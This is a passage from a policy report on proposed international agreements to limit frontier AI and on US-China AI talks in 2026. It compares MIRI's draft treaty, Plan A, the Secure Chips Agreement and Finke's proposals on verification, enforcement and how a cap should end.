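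They reject the simpler complaint that reassuring an adversary concedes too much. The United States would benefit from avoiding a war even if it expected to win. During the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of defeating the Soviet Union. A government that has no wish to trample anyone also gives up little by promising not to, and Washington could make that promise to every state, with or without an AI programme.

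Benefits are more open to abuse because they are valuable and scarce. Offering them early and on the same terms to all, as O'Keefe's open membership would largely do, gives countries less reason to start a programme just to bargain it away. Few countries could convincingly threaten to develop frontier AI anyway, since they would first have to buy tens of thousands of chips. Equal terms would not work for China, which has a real programme and would demand more than a country without one. Benefits large enough to stop China would therefore reward it for having raced, and Washington would have to weigh that against the danger of letting the race continue.

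## Draft agreements and the talks under way

Researchers have proposed several agreements that each combine monitoring, chip controls, rewards and threats, though no government has adopted any of them. The United States and China have begun formal talks on AI, but an agreement on the topics they have announced, such as warning each other about serious incidents, would leave both free to continue development.

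### Who would join and what they would limit

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets the strictest limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervised those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary companies. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, which is typical, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to perform 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a model without the required approval, but would find it very hard to train one above the banned threshold.

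MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Developers have already released models above that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. The draft would therefore also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or undermined the monitoring. It would let people keep using today's AI.

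In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it presents as a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. Both governments declare their computing power, auditors check the sites, and development pauses from 2035 to 2040. The plan lets computing power grow but tries to slow improvements in algorithms.

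Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would permit frontier training under regulation. To import advanced chips, a state would have to regulate frontier AI at home, and an international agency would certify its rules. A rival of the United States could in principle qualify, whereas the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule rationed chips worldwide largely according to a country's relations with the United States.

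Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a cap on training computation as given and asks how it should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, but that some states less able to develop frontier AI have not.

| Proposal | Who joins | What it limits | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the United States and China, open to others | Large training runs, unmonitored groups of chips, some research | Sanctions, then disruption of the forbidden project |
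| Plan A | The United States and China | The pace of development, with a pause from 2035 to 2040 | Audits, and ways to destroy new computing power if the deal fails |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States with certified regulation | Chip exports to all other states | Loss of chip imports |
| Finke's scenario | China and the NATO members | Computation used to train a model | Mainly reputation |

### What members gain and holdouts risk

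MIRI wants every country to take part because it expects partial agreements to fail quickly. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The draft offers reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition could withdraw that access, whereas a state that abandoned its regulation under the Secure Chips Agreement would keep the chips it had already imported.

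States that refused to join MIRI's coalition would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions and visa bans. If they still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project. Together, the United States and China would have a better chance of stopping such a project than either has of stopping the other. Iran could manufacture new centrifuges after an attack, but very few states can make their own AI chips, so a holdout that lost its data centre would struggle to replace it. The threat is less believable against a nuclear-armed holdout such as India. It might also lead other states to hide their work, as Iraq did after 1981.

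The coalition would have much less power over its two leaders. Finke assumes that no signatory can physically stop another's development and that the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation, perhaps along with sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council. A good reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with others, and Finke is not sure that a state with advanced AI will have much reason to trade. Some researchers have proposed chips that would run only with the consent of all signatories, so that each could halt the others' projects by withholding a digital key. Finke hopes engineers will build such chips but does not assume they will.

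When Gan tested Plan A, he found that growing computing power leaves each side less time to respond to a breakout. The plan's provision for destroying new computing power addresses this problem. If both countries lost the chips they had added under the agreement, neither could use them to race. But a government planning a breakout would first try to disable the means of destruction. Even if its chips were destroyed, it would keep any better algorithms it had found.

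### Whether research should be secret or open

All four proposals need a way to find undeclared chips. MIRI's draft combines most of the methods discussed earlier, including supply-chain records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to declared chips until more secure hardware was ready. The 16-chip limit makes their task very large. Tens of thousands of data centres could hold about 100 H100s each, so MIRI wants owners to move their chips into fewer, larger sites.

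Research is harder to monitor, and Plan A's supporters and critics disagree about whether to publish it. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, quoted the plan's proposal that ideas be "totally transparent to the public" and feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then achieve little. The critic wanted researchers to need security clearance, and wanted China and the United States to keep officials constantly present in each other's laboratories.

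One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers of AI and developers' safety claims, but was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could limit these harms. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments shared the secrets and both knew the efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. The agreement would then survive only if each government feared the resulting system too much to run it even in secret. This is the high-cost case in Abraham and colleagues' game, where neither side wants to cheat on a rival that complies.

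Another participant in the discussion suggested limiting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, and thought this could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Nobody has tested that estimate, but a limit on chips would be easier to verify than a limit on research. However, governments would have to forgo data centres they want for ordinary commercial uses.

### How a limit would end

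An agreement needs a rule for ending or loosening its limits, and Finke argues that researchers have neglected the question of what that rule should be. The rule matters even while the limits are in force, because developers who expect them to expire on a known date can spend the preceding months preparing to race.

A cap on training computation also loosens over time, as a given ability takes less computation to reach. If the computation needed fell sixfold a year, a training run at the cap after five years could match one that would need about 7,800 times as much computation today. If it fell threefold a year, the run could match one that would need about 240 times as much. Progress would probably be slower under a cap, because researchers could not test their ideas in larger models, but Finke acknowledges that such a cap would not pause development.

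MIRI's draft would keep its limits in place until it was safe to proceed, which could take decades. According to Finke, the conditions for lifting them include scientific agreement that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong protection against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and a single, internationally monitored development project. These address the reasons for the limits, but rivals could disagree for years about whether the conditions had been met. Requiring a joint project would also give a veto to any state whose participation was essential.

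Finke compares several possible conditions.

| Condition for loosening the limit | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Everyone can see when it arrives | The danger may be no smaller by then |
| Approval by a council of experts | Its members can judge actual progress in safety | Governments may weigh the dangers differently and resent the council |
| A period without serious AI incidents | Existing records can be used to check it | Weaker systems may be safe when stronger ones would not be, and someone could stage an incident |
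| A joint global project | It would reduce pressure to race | It requires unprecedented cooperation |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose safety conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state that wants to race could therefore escape the cap by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. Under MIRI's draft, disagreement would prolong the limits, so a state that wanted them to continue would have the stronger position.

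States could also leave Finke's agreement early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened their interests. For example, a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips for a training run at the cap and start building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If a signatory gave notice when construction started, a four-month notice period would free it at about the time the data centre opened, while a one-year period would bind it for another eight months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

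Past agreements offer little guidance on how to end a limit once it has achieved its purpose. Finke examined eight cases, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties, and found that none had specific criteria for doing so. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. In 2002, for example, the United States withdrew from the treaty that had limited missile defences since 1972. President Bush cited the threat from terrorists and rogue states. A country may therefore leave an agreement even if its original rival is complying.

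The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer precedent for limiting machines that nobody has built yet. It restricted the size and guns of future warships for countries that had fought on the same side in the First World War. Finke counts it as a relative success, although several of those countries later broke its rules or its spirit and Japan gave notice to end it.

### Cheating and one-sided compliance

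In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such agreements altogether. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that Beijing favours arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

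The Soviet record matters, particularly the secret biological weapons programme. But if Beijing saw a limit as a way to hold back American companies, it would probably have proposed one, and it has not done so publicly. China's foreign ministry also criticised Amodei when he called for slower development. Dodge and Hochberg point instead to China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which they think would spread technology to China and burden the leader with regulation. Beijing may hope for this, but the organisation would not limit anyone's training runs.

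Their point about domestic law is stronger. An American engineer who reported a secret project could turn to courts, journalists and Congress, while a Chinese engineer would have much less protection. Interviews and whistleblowers would therefore reveal more about American cheating than about Chinese cheating. MIRI's draft does not assume trust and lets both governments use their own intelligence services to check compliance. This helps, but an agreement between the two would still have to rely more on counting chips than on people's willingness to talk.

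Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein. They say that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument. Like the dead zone that Vaynman and Volpe describe, this problem hinders limits on how people use AI more than it hinders a cap on training. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors cannot check chip-hours either, but the engineering studies conclude that inspectors could do some checks now and others after several years of work.

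Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of weak enforcement includes the cases of three men charged in Singapore in February 2025 with disguising the destination of Nvidia servers, and of 11 Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Such cases are a problem for any agreement, but also for the policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer, in which the United States denies China chips, equipment and expertise without China's cooperation. They cite estimates that this control would lose half its strength in five to ten years. If the Chinese government signed an agreement and meant to comply, it might at least help to find smuggled chips.

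The disagreement depends largely on what each side fears. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible because they think the best defence against an advanced AI system is a better one. MIRI accepts that under its draft the United States would lose its lead, might expose secrets and would forgo useful technology. It thinks these losses are justified because it considers even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable and believes developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Someone who thought this danger negligible would have little reason to accept the losses.

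### A pact imposed on other countries

The coalition in MIRI's draft agreement would have an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. Other states would have to obey limits they had not negotiated, or face sanctions and eventually sabotage. Their governments might fear that the United States and China would later loosen the rules for themselves, and both countries would keep their existing models and chip industries in the meantime. MIRI admits that its draft creates some routes to authoritarian abuse, but thinks the present course creates more.

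The paper replies that the council reflects where power already lies, and that a small council can change the rules quickly as technology develops. It expects the council to admit other powerful states and those with particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands might qualify because it controls the most advanced lithography machines, but most countries would not. Another reason to include unwilling states, according to Finke, is that the dangers threaten all of humanity, including countries that develop no AI.

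These replies explain why the two powers might lead but do not show that other governments would accept their lead. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested nuclear weapons. It now claims to speak for poorer countries on AI, and would have to accept limits written by its rival China. A seat on the council might matter more to India than chips or money. Most other states could not train a frontier model, so they would give up little by accepting the limit, though inspectors would enter their universities and companies under the 16-chip rule.

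### Chinese positions on limits

Chinese officials say they want AI to be safe but have not proposed restricting its development. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In his reported remarks, he did not mention training runs, chips or a slower pace of development.

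*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the state-run China Economic Net, sets out this approach more fully. It suggests that the two countries work together on where AI should be used, how to keep it controllable, how to prevent malicious use and how to handle emergencies. It also condemns barriers to technology and trade, which it says raise the cost of innovation and hold back both countries' industries. The commentary treats safety and continued growth as compatible.

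Chinese experts also connect cooperation with relief from American restrictions. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told the Global Times that Washington should take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced, after the newspaper described the new rule on renting chips. His comment suggests that an American offer to ease chip controls would matter to Beijing, though it doesn't show what Beijing would give in return.

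Some proposals in China go beyond general statements. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University wants safety claims that outsiders can verify cryptographically, as an earlier section described. In an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared duty to test models would be easier to accept than a cap, because neither side would have to stop. It could still slow a developer if the rules blocked the release of models that failed the tests.

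### Calls from AI companies to slow down

According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Amodei, Anthropic's head, repeated the call for slower development in his September essay, but he also wanted to keep China short of chips, so Beijing had reason to see this as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

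Company heads can slow their own laboratories, but they cannot bind a rival or inspect one abroad. Developers already publish conditions that a model must meet before release, and Finke suggests they could make a more practical contribution by working out which conditions would justify raising an international limit. These would be useful to negotiators, but the companies should not set them alone because they would profit from easy conditions.

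The September agreement between Washington and Beijing followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from technology and political figures (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The calls may have added urgency, but they did not start the talks. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the two countries would discuss good practice and ways to keep advanced models from terrorists and other non-state groups. He said talks were possible because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). By that reasoning, a government that is behind has little to gain from talks, and Washington could become less willing to continue them if its lead narrows.

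### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in New York. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to Wallstreetcn's report of a Chinese commerce ministry briefing. The ministry said follow-up work would remain within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This could help negotiators trade chips or minerals for restraint, but it could also allow the next tariff dispute to disrupt work on safety.

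During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the separate accounts they published. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again by November, while the Chinese text described an AI dialogue that would meet in November. According to CBS News, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used "artificial intelligence".

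Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not mean that it deals specifically with systems far more capable than people. The difference would matter in a treaty, because a ban using the White House's meaning would cover ordinary chatbots, while one using MIRI's would leave today's AI available.

Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel would let either country warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two governments, The Straits Times reports. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would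 happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

An incident channel could reduce the chance that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. It would not reveal secret development, because each side would decide what to report. If the number of incidents later helped determine when a limit ended, as in one of the conditions Finke considers, governments would have a reason to hide some.

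### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on renting chips took effect. In its account of the meeting, China promised closer cooperation on AI, but neither government announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The following day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific military limit, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.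 The same article says that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands, so the understanding Bessent described would extend an earlier one.

Neither government has explained how it would monitor the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to define a major operation and decide how much a human must do in one. A commander who approved a whole campaign would be involved in it even if AI chose every target. Whatever the definition, the understanding restricts how armies use AI and allows both countries to train any model they can.

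Reports of Trump's views on regulation are hard to reconcile. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he told the other leaders in Shenzhen the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant national rules or a bilateral arrangement, but he gave no details.

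The two countries had confirmed a separate AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There appears to be no public report that it took place or produced any result. Governments do not always announce such meetings, so it may still have taken place.

As of early December 2026, no government has publicly accepted a limit on frontier AI development. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have to settle tariff cuts, the dispute over chips, and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January.
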